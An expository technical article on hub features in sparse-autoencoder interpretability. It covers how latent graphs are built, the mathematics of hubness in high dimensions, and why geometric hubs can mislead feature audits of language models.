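# Hub features in interpretability: high-dimensional geometry, real function and the effect on audits

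## Features, the graphs built from them, and what counts as a hub

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, in terms a person can follow. Researchers often split a model's internal state into thousands or millions of learned units and draw graphs of how those units relate. In many of these graphs, a few units, called hubs, link to very many others. A natural interpretation is that hubs are important parts of the model. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, interprets the most connected units of a biological model as bottlenecks "through which information must flow".

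Hubs can also come from high-dimensional geometry. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that they appear even among random points in a space with many dimensions, where no computation is involved. A unit with links to thousands of others may therefore be central to the model's computation or only to the geometry of the space. Which of these is true depends first on what "link" means, and the literature uses the word for at least five different things.

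### From activation vectors to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back into it, so almost any component can directly affect any later one.

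Individual numbers in an activation vector rarely correspond to anything readable. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in Arabic") than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction. At most *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls this overlap interference, meaning that two feature directions have a nonzero inner product, so activity along one registers faintly along the other. The standard view is that interference is noise the model has to filter out. But according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), overlap can reinforce the signal when features are correlated, so it is not always just a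 side effect of having too few dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $a$ and computes a nonnegative activation $h_j(a)$ for each of $m$ units. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(a)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of unit $j$, normally a vector of length one, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the squared error $\|a-\hat{a}\|^2$. Because $m$ is larger than the number of dimensions, good reconstruction alone would be easy and uninformative, so training also needs a sparsity constraint, which lets only a few units be active at once. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to impose sparsity. One adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The other, TopK, keeps the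 $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that a public TopK dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 32,768 units and keeps 16 of them at each token. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so the dictionary has 64 directions per dimension.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned unit, an activation together with its direction, and "feature" for the property that a latent may capture. The distinction matters because training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so a latent may not correspond to a feature. Researchers usually try to find out whether it does by reading the texts on which it fires. Many papers call the latent itself a feature, which makes it easy to forget that the correspondence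 needs checking.

An SAE re-expresses a state of the model, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a version whose latents read from one layer and write to all later ones, with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then froze the attention patterns and normalization factors on a given prompt, which makes the remaining computation between latents linear. The input to each latent is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier latents and a few other sources, which an attribution graph displays. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The graph describes the replacement directly and the original model only indirectly.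 In an 18-layer test model, a replacement built from the largest transcoder agreed with the original about the most likely next token in half of the cases.

An audit based on features tries to establish which concepts drive a model's behaviour, including concepts that the auditor did not think to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding these unexpected concepts. Simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering a concept named in advance, but a dictionary can reveal an unexpected concept that biases the output. However, even a modest public set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 425,984 latents over 26 layers, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which is too many for an auditor to read. Sorting latents by their number of links is an obvious way to decide which to read first, but it helps only if the links are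 meaningful.

### Five meanings of "connected"

Linking latents by the closeness of their decoder directions takes the least compute. Two latents are neighbours if the cosine of the angle between $d_j$ and $d_k$ is large, which can be calculated without any text. For instance, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compute each latent's average cosine to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

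Co-activation graphs are built from data, connecting two latents if they tend to fire on the same tokens or in the same sentences. A common score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of places where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) computed it for latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, along with a measure they call sufficiency, which is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does. The choice of measure can determine whether a latent counts as a hub. Suppose a latent in the later layer fires on half of all tokens, and one in the earlier layer fires on one token in a thousand. Their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.002. If the two fire independently, however, the sufficiency of the rare latent for the common one is 0.5, and the same holds for every other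 rare latent that fires independently of the common one. A low cutoff on sufficiency would therefore make the common latent a hub, while a cutoff on Jaccard similarity would leave it almost isolated.

How close two latents are in direction need not match how often they fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a dictionary with perfect reconstruction can contain two latents with identical directions that never fire together, and that another can contain two latents at right angles that always do. In the first case, two latents split one feature, each covering half of the inputs. In the second, each latent carries one component of a vector whose components always occur together. A hub in a graph built from directions may therefore not be a hub in one built from co-activation.

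Virtual weights are about influence rather than resemblance. One latent writes its decoder direction into the residual stream, and a later latent reads the stream through its encoder. The virtual weight is the inner product of the two, which gives the direct linear effect of the first latent on the second. For the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues the formula is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_{s}^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

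where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what latent $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of latent $t$, and the sum runs over the layers between them. Practically every pair gets some nonzero value, including pairs that never fire together, and part of these values is interference with no effect on behaviour.

To measure influence by ablation, the researcher sets one latent to zero, runs the model again and records which other latents change. Of the five measures, this is the closest to what people mean by "the model uses it", and the measures that take less compute are imperfect substitutes. Balcells and colleagues found that the correlation between two latents' activations only weakly tracks the ablation effect. Ameisen and colleagues did better with influence scores that add up all paths through an attribution graph. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation.

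Li tested the linear prediction on a pair of TopK dictionaries in adjacent layers of Pythia-70M. The test used derivatives, a form of virtual weight that accounts for the computation between the two layers, to predict how the later latents would change when an earlier one was set to zero. The median error was 0.739 of the size of the true change, where predicting no change would score 1. Most of that error came from the TopK rule. In 84% of cases the ablation changed which latents were selected, but the linear prediction assumes that the selection stays the same. When Li reapplied the rule to the predicted scores, the error fell to 0.121. In a pair of dictionaries without a TopK cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, so such a large gap may be specific to TopK.

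The last kind of link joins latents from two dictionaries. Researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, then match latents between the runs to see which ones recur. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner, while many-to-one matching gives each latent its closest counterpart, so a single latent can be the partner of many. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two such runs shared only 42% of their latents, and the choice of matching rule made little difference to which latents counted as shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two rules gave sets with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. This is some evidence that hubs do not seriously distort this comparison, at least among the pairs that match well.

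### Fixed lists and thresholds

Each of these measures gives a number for a pair of latents. Building a graph from these numbers requires a rule for which pairs to link. One rule links each latent to its $k$ closest others. Another links every pair whose number is above a threshold.

| Connection | Rule | Links that each latent sends |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | Ten nearest by cosine (Lim and colleagues) | Always 10 |
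| Co-activation | Jaccard similarity above 0.1 (Balcells and colleagues) | Varies |
| Virtual weight, times activation | Influence on the output, after pruning (Ameisen and colleagues) | Varies |
| Ablation | Effect size above 0.5, consistency above 0.7 (Kendiukhov) | From 0 to 2,138 |
| Match, many-to-one | Closest counterpart in the other dictionary | Always 1, before any cutoff |

Graphs built with the same kind of similarity measure can use different rules for keeping links. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) also uses Jaccard similarity, but it keeps each latent's strongest neighbours and then makes the links run both ways. If a link is kept whenever either latent is on the other's list of strongest neighbours, a latent that appears on many lists ends up with many links, however short its own list is.

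The mathematical theory of hubs concerns fixed-length lists of nearest neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues remark in passing that hubness does not occur in graphs that join all points within a given distance, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) calls the reason for this difference unclear. Applying a result about nearest-neighbour lists to a graph of ablation effects or pruned attributions therefore requires a separate argument. Threshold graphs can still have unevenly spread links, as Kendiukhov's ablation graph clearly does.

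### Counting neighbours

For fixed lists, the basic quantity is the k-occurrence of a point $x$, written $N_k(x)$, which is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. A hub is a point whose k-occurrence is far above average. There is no agreed cutoff. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, use $k = 10$ and call a point a hub if $N_{10} \geq 100$, ten times the number they would expect if neighbour relations were symmetric. An antihub appears in no other point's list, so $N_k = 0$. Some authors, including Radovanović and colleagues, also count points that appear in very few lists.

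To describe a whole data set, researchers mostly use the k-skewness, the standardized third moment of the k-occurrences:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k - \mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $N_k$. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few points pull far ahead of the rest. Nielsen and colleagues regard a value of 3 as high already. Skewness says little about the neglected end, so *GICDM* (2026) lists the share of antihubs as a separate measure.

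As a small example, suppose six latents have decoder directions in three dimensions, and each latent links to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For latents C and D, the inner product is $-1 + 2 + 1 = 2$ and the lengths are $\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{6}$, so their cosine similarity is $2/\sqrt{18} \approx 0.47$.

| Latent | Direction (before scaling to length one) | Two nearest neighbours | Named by | $N_2$ |
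|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | B (0.71), C (0.58) | B, C, D, E, F | 5 |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | C (0.82), A (0.71) | A, C, F | 3 |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | B (0.82), A (0.58) | A, B, D | 3 |
| D | (−1, 2, 1) | C (0.47), A (0.41) | nobody | 0 |
| E | (−2, −1, 1) | A (0.41), F (0.25) | nobody | 0 |
| F | (1, −3, 1) | B (0.43), A (0.30) | E | 1 |

A appears in every other latent's nearest-neighbor list, and D and E appear in none. The k-skewness is mild (0.33), but six points leave little room for a long tail.

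The last column adds up to 12, and it had to. Six latents fill two places each, which makes twelve places, and every place adds one to somebody's k-occurrence. For $n$ points in general,

$$\sum_{x} N_k(x) = k\,n$$

so the average k-occurrence is always exactly $k$, whatever the data look like. A hub can only take its places from other points. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with $k = 10$ there are 327,680 places. If 1% of the latents had a k-occurrence of 500, they would take half of these, and the average for everybody else would drop from 10 to about 5. The neglected latents need not all be antihubs, but some latents must fall below $k$ whenever others rise above it. For an auditor who moves through a dictionary from neighbour to neighbour, this is the practical cost: the walk keeps returning to the hubs, and a latent like D never comes up.

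The same sum holds for many-to-one matching, with $k = 1$ and the lists running from one dictionary to the other. No similar sum holds for thresholds. If a link between the six latents requires a cosine above 0.5, only A, B and C have links, two each, so there is no hub. At 0.4 there are seven links, and A has four of them. Fixed-length lists also force weak links into the graph. E's list must include a second neighbour, and the closest one available is F, at a cosine of 0.25.

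### Nuisance hubs and meaningful hubs

A point can have a high k-occurrence for different reasons, and the count alone does not show which one applies. Nielsen and colleagues use the term nuisance hubs for points that become popular only because distances in many dimensions grow nearly equal, so that a point slightly nearer the centre of the data appears in many neighbour lists without being close to anything "in any meaningful sense". They contrast these with hubs in next-token prediction, where the neighbours of each stretch of text are the tokens that the model finds most probable, and the hubs are "the", "and" and the comma. These tokens are hubs because they are common in English, and removing them would make the model worse.

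A hub is meaningful if its many links reflect frequency, content or causal use, which are three different findings for an audit. Some SAE latents fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they represent something real in the model. Such a latent may well be a meaningful hub by co-activation without affecting the particular answer under audit. Winnicki and colleagues filter out generic latents, such as those for punctuation, before drawing links, because otherwise the graph mostly shows patterns common to all text.

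A latent's popularity can also come from both geometry and content. If its k-occurrence is 400, for example, 150 of that might come from geometry and the rest from content. To separate the two, a researcher also has to count the hubs in a null model, a randomized version of the data that keeps the geometry and destroys the content. Latent A doesn't need this test because it has no activations, text or model behind it. It is only a direction in the middle of the other five, so it appears in all five of their neighbor lists because of geometry alone.

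## Mathematical theory: why high dimensions produce hubs, and when they do not

Among thousands of random points, a central position like latent A's has almost no effect on how many neighbour lists a point appears on in three dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it can put the point on hundreds. The theory explains this change and identifies kinds of data in which hubs do not form in any number of dimensions. Decoder directions are close to such data because they all have length one, so whether they form hubs depends mainly on whether they share a mean direction.

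### Distance concentration

In standard normal data, each of $d$ coordinates is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. As $d$ grows, a point's distance from the origin has a mean of about $\sqrt{d}$, while its standard deviation levels off at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The standard deviation is 42% of the mean in three dimensions, 7% in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 10,000. Distances between pairs of points behave the same way. This decline in the spread of distances relative to their size, which becomes negligible in high dimensions, is called distance concentration.

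Hubness often occurs in the same data, but it is a different phenomenon. A neighbour list depends only on the order of the distances. Adding 1,000 to every distance would make them all nearly equal, yet every list would stay the same. Hubs need something else, which is that the same points come early in the order for many different queries. (A query is the point whose neighbours one is looking for, and the candidates are all the other points.)

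### Spatial centrality and Theorem 1

Points near the centre of the data have exactly this advantage. Let $c$ be the mean of the data set, and let $q$ run over all its points. Then for any point $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|a-q\|^2 = \|a-c\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_q\|q-c\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every $a$, so a point closer to the mean is closer, on average, to the data. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) proves this for any distribution. Radovanović and colleagues call a point's closeness to the others its spatial centrality.

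The identity holds in three dimensions as much as in 3,000, so it cannot explain hubs by itself. What changes is how much the average matters for neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points and compared each point's $N_5$ with its distance from the mean:

| Coordinates | Dimensions | Skewness of $N_5$ | Rank correlation of $N_5$ with distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
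| Uniform | 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Uniform | 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 |
| Uniform | 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 |
| Normal | 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Normal | 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| Normal | 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, the number of times each point appears among other points' nearest neighbours is distributed much like the number of links per node in a random graph. By 20 dimensions, a point's distance from the mean is already a good predictor of how often it appears.

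Their Theorem 1 describes part of this change for standard normal data. Write $\mu_{\chi(d)}$ and $\sigma_{\chi(d)}$ for the mean and standard deviation of a point's distance from the origin. Now choose two points at distances

$$\lambda_{d,1} = \mu_{\chi(d)} + c_1\,\sigma_{\chi(d)}, \qquad \lambda_{d,2} = \mu_{\chi(d)} + c_2\,\sigma_{\chi(d)}, \qquad c_1 < c_2 \le 0$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ fix the relative positions of the two points, so that one can follow "the same" pair as $d$ changes. Let $\mu_{\chi(d,\lambda)}$ be the average distance from a point at distance $\lambda$ from the origin to points drawn from the data distribution. The difference between the two averages is

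$$\Delta\mu_d = \mu_{\chi(d,\lambda_{d,2})} - \mu_{\chi(d,\lambda_{d,1})}$$

According to the theorem, there is some $d_0$ such that for every $d > d_0$,

$$\Delta\mu_d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta\mu_{d+2} > \Delta\mu_d$$

The more central point is closer to the data on average, and the difference in average distance grows with the number of dimensions. The theorem does not give a value for $d_0$, but simulations by Radovanović and colleagues suggest that it is low, often zero.

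The lead does not grow forever. Expanding the averages for large $d$ gives

$$\Delta\mu_d \approx \frac{c_2-c_1}{2} - \frac{c_1^2-c_2^2}{8\sqrt{2d}}$$

A point two standard deviations closer to the origin than expected ($c_1=-2$) has a lead over a point at the expected distance ($c_2=0$) of about 0.59 in three dimensions and 0.96 in 100, and the lead approaches 1 as the dimension grows. In 100 dimensions, the lead is small compared with the typical distance of 14, but it is larger than the standard deviation of the distances from either point to the rest, which is about 0.85.

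An increase from 0.59 to 0.96 is too small to account for the jump in skewness from 0.12 to 19.21. The rest of the explanation is that low-dimensional neighbourhoods are local. With 10,000 points in three dimensions, almost every query has other points very near it, so a distant central point cannot appear on its list. Geometry also limits how many points can share a single nearest neighbour, to at most 2 on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. This limit is closely related to the number of equal spheres that can touch one sphere, and it grows exponentially with dimension. In 100 dimensions the limit no longer matters, and no candidate is close to the query, so being slightly closer on average can decide which points make the list.

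Theorem 1 concerns average distances and does not directly describe $N_k$. Radovanović and colleagues leave the formal link to skewness at finite $d$ for future work. For normally distributed data, though, a short calculation gives the size of the hubs.

### How large a hub can get in Gaussian data

The squared distance between a query $y$ and a candidate $x$ is

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|y\|^2 + \|x\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$$

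The term $\|y\|^2$ is the same for every candidate $x$, so the nearest neighbours of $y$ are the points with the smallest $\|x\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$.

The first of these terms does not depend on the query, so a candidate with a small $\|x\|^2$ has the same advantage on every list. The inner product changes from query to query and is as often negative as positive. For standard normal data, $\|x\|^2$ has variance $2d$ across candidates, and $2\,x\cdot y$ has variance $4d$ for a query of typical length. The two are uncorrelated, so the total variance is $6d$, and a third of it comes from the length term, which is the same in every ranking.

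To see what this does to the most central of 10,000 points, let $d$ be large enough for both terms to be approximately normal, and measure everything in units of $\sqrt{d}$:

1. To be among the five nearest of 10,000, a candidate must be in the lowest 0.05% of the ranking, which is 3.29 standard deviations below the mean. One standard deviation is $\sqrt{6}$, so the cutoff lies 8.06 below the mean.
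2. The most central point should have a squared length about 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, the level that one normal value in 10,000 falls below. One standard deviation of squared length is $\sqrt{2}$, which gives this point a head start of 5.26 on every list.
3. The inner product has to supply the remaining 2.80. Its standard deviation is 2, so it must be 1.40 standard deviations in the right direction, which happens for 8% of queries.

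So the most central point is on about 800 of the 10,000 lists, compared with an average of 5. The order of magnitude is plausible, because the $N_5$ axis runs to 800 in the plot by Radovanović and colleagues for normal data in 100 dimensions. But the estimate is probably too high for $d=100$. The smallest squared length among 10,000 points is nearer 56 than the 47 that the normal approximation implies, and a short vector also has smaller inner products with the queries. Allowing for both effects gives a count between 300 and 400 in a typical sample.

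The same reasoning explains why uniform data have milder hubs. If the coordinates are uniform, the squared distance from the centre varies less, so the length term accounts for a sixth of the ranking variance instead of a third. The large-$d$ estimate for the most central point falls from about 800 to about 260.

Adding more points makes the largest hub bigger. In the large-$d$ limit, the most central point has an $N_5$ of about 170 in a sample of 1,000 normal points and about 4,000 in a sample of 100,000. The average $N_5$ is 5 in both. In a larger sample, the most central point is closer to the center and has more nearest-neighbor lists to appear on.

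Hara and colleagues tested the role of the length term on 1,000 normally distributed points in 1,000 dimensions. They subtracted each point's squared distance to the centroid from the score, leaving only the inner product of the centred vectors. Removing this term, which all the lists had in common, eliminated most of the hubness, reducing the skewness of $N_{10}$ from 2.83 to 0.38.

Geometry alone can produce hubs that also look like bottlenecks, so using a graph statistic other than the number of links would not reveal that these hubs are empty of content. Network researchers often use betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths run through a node, to find nodes that hold a graph together. Radovanović and colleagues found that, in uniform random data, its correlation with $N_5$ rises from 0.31 in three dimensions to 0.65 in 100.

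### Data without a centre

If hubs arise because some points lie near a centre, they should disappear when no position is central. The standard example is the Poisson process, which scatters points at random, with the same average density everywhere, over an infinite space. Newman and Rinott (1985), in *Nearest neighbors and Voronoi volumes in high-dimensional point processes*, prove that $N_1$, the number of points whose nearest neighbour is a given point, approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as $d$ grows. Under that distribution, 37% of points are the nearest neighbour of no other point, 37% of exactly one, and only 2% of four or more, so hubs do not emerge as the dimension grows.

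A torus gives the same result. It is a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so a path that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. An ordinary cube has boundaries and therefore a middle, even when points are spread evenly inside it. In *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) simulated a Poisson process and found that skewness emerged once they introduced boundaries.

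Their later paper explains why the boundaries matter so much. When a unit cube is marked out within a Poisson process, the probability that a point in the cube has its nearest neighbour outside it approaches 1 as $d$ grows, because the point is almost certain to be near at least one of the cube's many faces. If the data are instead confined to the cube, nearly every point loses its nearest neighbour and gets a new one from inside, which is more likely to be a central point.

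No point on a sphere's surface is more central than any other. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) used this fact in a simulation in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. They drew 10,000 standard normal points, measured hubness with $k=10$, then scaled every point to length one and measured it again. Their measures were skewness and the Robin Hood score, which is the share of places in neighbour lists that would have to change for every point to appear equally often.

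| Dimensions | Skewness before scaling | Skewness after | Robin Hood score before | Robin Hood score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

The density of standard normal data depends only on a point's length, so scaling every point to length one spreads the points evenly over the sphere. The length term in the ranking is then the same for every candidate, and the hubs almost vanish even in 768 dimensions. Distances on this sphere still concentrate, so concentration alone doesn't produce hubs.

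This result depends on the mean being zero. When Nielsen and Hansen drew normal points around a nonzero mean and scaled them to length one, the counts became skewed again. Subtracting the mean before scaling restored the symmetry. Experiments by Radovanović and colleagues show the same contrast with cosine distance, which ignores length. They found hubs for data with coordinates between 0 and 1, whose vectors all lean towards the all-ones direction, but none for centred normal data.

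Replacing fixed-length lists with a threshold weakens a geometric hub but does not remove its cause. Radovanović and colleagues remark that threshold graphs have no hubs. This is true for points spread evenly through a space without boundaries, where every point has about the same number of others within reach, but not for all data. For the same 10,000 normal points in the large-$d$ limit, with the cutoff set so that the average point has five links, a calculation like the one above gives the most central point about 490 links. That is fewer than the 800 with fixed-length lists, because outlying queries no longer have to fill five places, but it is still almost 100 times the average.

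### The order of limits

Mathematicians knew of hubs in random data decades before machine learning researchers studied them. They gave hubs little attention, partly because two ways of taking the same limit lead to opposite conclusions about whether hubs appear.

Newman, Rinott and Tversky (1983), in *Nearest neighbors and Voronoi regions in certain point processes*, studied the distribution of $N_1$. In a cube, if the number of points $n$ goes to infinity first and the dimension $d$ afterwards, $N_1$ approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 1, so there are no hubs. Taking $d$ to infinity first can give a very different result. Newman and Rinott's general version covers points with independent, identically distributed coordinates and any distance that is a sum over coordinates, such as squared Euclidean distance. The outcome depends on a correlation,

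$$\beta = \mathrm{Corr}\big(g(X,Y),\, g(X,Z)\big)$$

where $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent values of one coordinate and $g$ is that coordinate's contribution to the distance. If $\beta$ is positive, a value of $X$ that is close to one random value tends to be close to another as well. Some values are then more central than others.

With $d$ going to infinity first:

- if $\beta = 0$, $N_1$ approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 1, and its variance approaches 1;
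- if $\beta > 0$, $N_1$ approaches 0 in distribution, while its variance goes to infinity.

In the second case, almost every point is nearest neighbour to no other point, and a vanishing fraction of points fill nearly all the lists, so the average of $N_1$ is still 1. For squared Euclidean distance, $\beta$ is 1/4 for normal coordinates and 1/7 for uniform ones, which fits the stronger hubs in normal data. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, all points have the same length and $\beta$ is 0, so high dimension doesn't produce hubs.

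Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, proposed the second moment of these counts as a measure of how centralized a set of points is. They wanted to use it to judge multidimensional scaling, which places objects in a space so that distances reflect their similarities. They played down the infinite-variance result, as did Newman and Rinott in separate work, citing simulations in which convergence was very slow. Radovanović and colleagues disagree. In their simulations, strong hubs appear long before the infinite limit, even if that limit is far off. With 10,000 points, skewness reaches 1.5 to 2 in 20 dimensions and is much higher in 100.

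Any real data set has finite $n$ and $d$, so each limit only approximates it. The hub-free limit is a good approximation only when there are so many points that each point's nearest neighbours lie in a region where the density is almost constant. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and the 32,768 directions of the Pythia-70M dictionary are far too few for 512 dimensions. The large-$d$ limit therefore describes this dictionary better, provided the directions are spread across most of those dimensions.

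Outside that theory, too, more points do not always weaken hubs. In *Localized Centering*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues describe a different type of hubness that occurs when the number of samples is large.

### Density gradients or dimension?

Low, Borgelt and colleagues (2013) questioned the role of dimension in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* As Nielsen and Hansen summarize the argument, steep changes in density, including those at the edge of a bounded data set, can produce strong hubness, but high intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions needed to describe the data) does not produce it by itself.

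Hara and colleagues illustrate the effect of density with the simplest case, points on a line that are more concentrated near the middle. If an arrow is drawn from each point to its nearest neighbour, the arrows tend to point towards the middle, because the nearest neighbour is more likely to be on the denser side. If the density is constant, each arrow is equally likely to point either way. Even with a density gradient, no hub appears on a line, since a point can have at most two incoming arrows. In many dimensions that limit no longer applies, and arrows from all sides can meet at the same central point.

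The simulations support both halves of this account, since neither a density gradient nor high dimension produces much skewness alone. Normal points in three dimensions have a density gradient but almost no skewness. Points spread evenly over a sphere in 768 dimensions have no gradient, and again almost no skewness. Low and colleagues are therefore right that high dimension is not enough on its own to cause hubs. But hubs are not a sampling artefact, because a larger sample from the same high-dimensional normal distribution would have them too.

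Much of the disagreement is about which factor to call the cause of hubs. Radovanović and colleagues already describe boundaries as the counterpart of spatial centrality, and both sides expect no hubs in a Poisson process. Because real data sets almost always have boundaries or uneven density, differences in hubness between them may still depend mainly on intrinsic dimension, as the comparison of 50 data sets in the next section suggests. When the data form clusters, the relevant centre is usually that of the cluster rather than of the whole data set.

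Radovanović and colleagues say that hubs lie in low-density regions, meaning that few points lie so close to the centre. In normally distributed data, the density per unit of volume is still highest at the centre, but in many dimensions the region around it has so little volume that it contains almost no points. The few points that do fall there become hubs, while outlying points far from everything else become antihubs.

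### What changes for decoder directions

For two decoder directions of length one,

$$\|d_j-d_k\|^2 = 2 - 2\,d_j\cdot d_k$$

so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbour lists, and the length term that produces hubs in Gaussian data is constant. If the directions are spread evenly over the sphere, theory predicts no hubs in a dictionary of any width.

A shared mean direction brings them back. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, give the argument for inner products. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the data, $x$ a random query, and $h$ and $\ell$ two candidates. The average difference between their similarities to the query is

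$$\mathbb{E}[\,h\cdot x - \ell\cdot x\,] = (h-\ell)\cdot\mu$$

Of two candidates, the one more aligned with $\mu$ is more similar to the queries on average. If the difference between the two similarities is distributed symmetrically across queries, that candidate is also more similar to over half of them. The candidate most aligned with $\mu$ has this advantage over every other, so it is likely to become a hub. If $\mu$ is zero, no candidate has an average advantage.

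Suzuki and colleagues checked this on 1,000 unit vectors in 300 dimensions, drawn from ten clusters that all lean towards the all-ones direction. The vectors most similar to the mean became the hubs. After they subtracted the mean, no vector had an $N_{10}$ above 33.

The strength of the effect in a dictionary of realistic size is easy to calculate. What follows is an illustration with invented cosines, not a measurement. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Let $m$ be the mean direction, scaled to length one, and let $a_j$ be the cosine between latent $j$ and $m$. Each latent then has a part along $m$ and a remainder at right angles to it. If $r_j$ is the direction of that remainder, the cosine between two latents is

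$$d_i\cdot d_j = a_i a_j + \sqrt{1-a_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;\, r_i\cdot r_j$$

Assume the remainders point in random directions, so their inner products $r_i\cdot r_j$ are close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2303} \approx 0.0208$. Let all latents have $a = 0.2$ except one, which has $a = 0.5$.

Two ordinary latents have an average cosine of $0.2\times0.2 = 0.04$, with a standard deviation of 0.0200. To be among the ten nearest of 16,384, an ordinary latent needs a cosine of about 0.105, which is 3.23 standard deviations above that average. The exceptional latent has an average cosine of $0.5\times0.2 = 0.10$ with every ordinary one, and a standard deviation of 0.0177, so it reaches the same cutoff at only 0.27 standard deviations above its own average. That happens for 40% of queries, which puts the latent on about 6,500 top-ten lists.

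Smaller differences in alignment also have large effects. Keeping the other latents at 0.2 and changing only the exceptional one gives:

| Cosine with the mean direction | Expected number of top-ten lists |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Less than 1 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | About 180 |
| 0.4 | About 1,500 |
| 0.5 | About 6,500 |

An average cosine of 0.04 between latents is small, but in this dictionary it is twice the random variation, and it can produce both a hub with 650 times the average number of links and latents that are on almost no lists. Using a cosine threshold instead would not remove the hub, because linking every pair with a cosine above 0.105 would give it about the same 6,500 links.

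The latent at 0.5 is on many lists because it and the other latents lean the same way along $m$. If the others had no component along $m$, it would be on only one or two lists, because its own component along $m$ would match nothing in them and its smaller remainder would make a high cosine less likely.

The weakest part of the illustration is its assumption that the remainders are random. Training can give related latents similar directions, and these latents would then displace a geometric hub from one another's neighbour lists. If each latent's tenth neighbour had a cosine of 0.15 instead of 0.105, the exceptional latent would be on about 38 lists instead of 6,500. That is still almost four times the average, but it would meet few definitions of a hub.

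## Measured hubs in ordinary data sets and in language models

Real data usually have related columns and clusters, unlike the random points in the theory. Related columns reduce the number of dimensions in which the points really vary, and clusters give the data many centres instead of one. Radovanović and colleagues measured $N_{10}$ in 50 real data sets to see how many hubs remain under these conditions. The data sets included standard machine learning benchmarks, gene expression measurements and texts represented by word counts.

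### Intrinsic dimension and the shuffling test

Skewness rises with dimension in the 50 data sets too, though less strongly than in the simulated data. It has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of columns and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension.

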